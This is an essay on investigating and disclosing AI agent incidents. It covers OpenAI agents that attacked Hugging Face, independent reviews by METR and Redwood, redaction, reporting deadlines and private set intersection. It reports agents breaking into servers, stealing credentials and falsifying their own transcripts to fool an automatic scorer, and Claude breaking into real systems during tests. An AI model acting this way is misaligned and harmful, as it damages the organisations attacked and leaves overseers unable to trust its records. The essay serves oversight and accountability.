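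Microsoft ran the system and had far more data than any customer, yet it missed the theft, and the board criticised it for relying on a customer to find it. Unlike Microsoft, the State Department knew which programs its staff normally used to read mail, so the same log entries had a higher D in Lorden's formula for the department. This is a reason to give customers the log even when the provider is already reading it.

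On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the theft, Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of data at no extra charge. It also extended the default retention period for those customers from 90 days to 180. In February 2024, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, whatever licence they held. The board recommended that cloud providers make such logging a standard part of their service.

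Free access to logs doesn't guarantee detection, because someone still has to write a rule and investigate its alerts, but a customer can't write rules for logs it doesn't receive. Companies that buy access to AI agents face a similar limit when the developer withholds a model's raw reasoning.

### Each company had half the evidence

According to the timeline quoted by skybrian, after the July attack Hugging Face reconstructed what the agents had done from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox. At first it didn't know whose agents they were, and its public notice of 16 July wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one with freely available weights.

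OpenAI had the other half: the agents' transcripts, with their reasoning, and the message board where they had posted stolen credentials.

The companies found the match on 20 July, four days after the public notice, when they compared the stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found two other clues, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account where the agents had kept their files. OpenAI told the public the next day.

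The notice of 16 July described the attack in general terms, without server addresses or account names, so a reader at OpenAI could not have searched the company's records for a match. Hugging Face had reason to be careful, because the storage account belonged to someone whose password had leaked, and publishing the account's name could have exposed that person or warned an attacker. Sending the details privately to the security teams of the main AI developers would have avoided most of that risk.

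For decades, security researchers who find a flaw in software have told its maker privately so that the maker can write a repair. OpenAI followed this custom on 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, when it told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. But a company that suspects someone else's AI agent has attacked it has no equally obvious place to send its evidence, because it doesn't know whose agent it was.

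The public learned about the earlier warning signs much later. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI executives had said for the first time, at a conference in Las Vegas, that agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The first message was 86 days old by then.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on 29 July, 16 days after the last action at Hugging Face, that the review would cover seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far OpenAI's own systems had been compromised, or how well the company had investigated the attack.

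The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six, because the first sets of data were incomplete.

| Visit | Data available | What the researchers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285. The full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same transcripts and the full message board | How the agents reasoned, and that most of the relevant activity was missing |
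| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events, and that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether they were complete, the researchers took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript they had been given. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they identified a likely author for 99 of 100 random messages.

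An outside investigator can use this method wherever two records overlap. If a company supplies both its agents' transcripts and the log of a service the agents used, the investigator can check each record for events missing from the other. The method works less well if the company or an agent has removed the same events from both.

The researchers could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They had more text than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read it. Greenblatt reports no sign that the model lied about what it read, but says the team might not have noticed if it had.

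OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they said it had not.

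METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The arrangement was also voluntary, which created a subtler pressure. The researchers acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure.

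The report came out on 26 August, 44 days after the last action at Hugging Face. That was too late to stop anything, but so was the first visit, which came after OpenAI had shut down the agents involved. The delays improved the findings, because the report would have missed the falsified records if OpenAI had held the researchers to the original two days.

Preparing data for outsiders can uncover incidents. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling files for METR, and that these included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million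 that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The victim of the January break-in had gone about seven months without an explanation, and might have waited longer if Anthropic had not been preparing the files for METR.

### What the private version changed

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the dangers of its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long account of how the company monitors agents used by its staff. The public gets a redacted version, but METR read the internal one.

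Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, and called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

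So a member of the public who carefully read everything available would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring. The redactions could have misled readers even if they were made honestly. A detailed example of a monitor failing is useful to anyone who wants to evade it, so a company has a security reason to withhold the same evidence that would lower a reader's confidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report and did not check it against logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

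In October Anthropic began offering independent evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have nearly the same access as an employee. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers received company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

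Deeper access has so far led to more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also describes Anthropic as having the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement. Anthropic could have blocked the earlier review entirely but redacted nothing, probably because that review contained less that a competitor would want.

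METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust its judgement. That matters most where METR and the company disagree. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public could not read this until 5 November, 113 days later. A warning this late can still correct the next assessment, but it is no use to anyone who would have acted on it in July.

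### Deadlines for telling a government

Lawmakers have started to set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, mostly to a government office rather than to the public.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Does it reach internal-only models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No, it covers systems on the EU market |
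| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Doubtful if the company never meant to release the model |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, since it largely follows California's definitions |

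The duties on high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so the first row has little practical effect yet. The voluntary code of practice adds detail to a binding duty in the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign the code also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

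The AI Act generally applies to models that a company has placed on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. The code asks companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a model used only for research may never come under the Act. Greenblatt estimates that about 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. A regulator might therefore have had a right to be told about the attack only because of the small minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

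California's law covers frontier models whether or not anyone outside the company can use them, because it defines them by the computing power used to train them, more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using these models internally, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so only officials see them.

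California defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but Greenblatt found that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report that.

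Every one of these clocks starts when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and went public on the 21st, well inside even New York's limit, so none of the deadlines would have brought the news forward. To help, a rule would have to cover the earlier warnings. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory. If that had been reportable:

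- a 72-hour limit would have expired on the evening of 8 July, almost three days before the first command on a Hugging Face server;
- a five-day limit would have expired on the evening of 10 July, about 20 hours before that command;
- a 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

An official who received the report on 8 July would have needed the expertise to see what it implied and the power to order a pause. The reporting duties in the table don't by themselves give officials that power. They also don't require the developer to notify the company attacked by its agents, even though that company has the most to gain from hearing quickly. A duty to notify affected parties within, say, 24 hours of finding their credentials in an agent's files would take little effort to meet. OpenAI sent such a notice on 20 July without a legal deadline, and that message solved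 the case.

### Sharing evidence without handing over everything

Companies have good reasons not to give everyone access to their logs, since an agent's transcript can contain customers' messages and working passwords. Hugging Face used its own computers to analyse the attack, and noted as a benefit that none of the credentials in the attackers' log left its systems.

Each organization given access to the record is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR itself. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both cases near-misses and spent more on security. If an evaluator collected copies of several companies'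 logs, the collection would be worth much more to a thief than any one company's logs.

Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to assess, because the company decides what counts as a trade secret. The concern is legitimate, since a model's raw reasoning can help a competitor train its own model. But that reasoning may also show the model misbehaving, which gives the company another reason to withhold it.

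Letting evaluators read records on the company's premises deals with much of this, because copies don't leave the building and the public still gets the evaluator's conclusions, with a statement of whether the redactions mattered. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each company still chooses whom to invite.

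On-site reading would not have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI find each other. They needed to compare lists of credentials, server addresses and accounts without revealing the rest of their evidence. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection does this. In a simple version:

1. Both companies turn each item x on their lists into a large number H(x), using the same public hash function.
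2. Hugging Face picks a secret number a and sends OpenAI the value H(x)ᵃ for each of its items. OpenAI picks a secret number b and sends back H(y)ᵇ for each of its own.
3. Each company raises the values it received to the power of its own secret number.
4. They compare the results. If x and y are the same item, the results match, because (H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ.

The companies do this arithmetic in a system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from H(x)ᵃ to the original item. Each company learns which items are on both lists and roughly how long the other's list is. A group of AI developers and hosting companies could run this comparison automatically whenever one of them reported an attack, before anyone had a reason to suspect a particular member.

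A dishonest member could use the method to find out what another company had seen by submitting guesses. Access tokens are too long to guess, but server addresses are easier to guess, so members would need a cap on how many items they could submit. A match also requires both companies to have extracted the item from their logs. OpenAI did not find the stolen credentials until 20 July, so when the companies first spoke on 17 July, only the address of OpenAI's own server could have produced a match, and only if Hugging Face had already found it.
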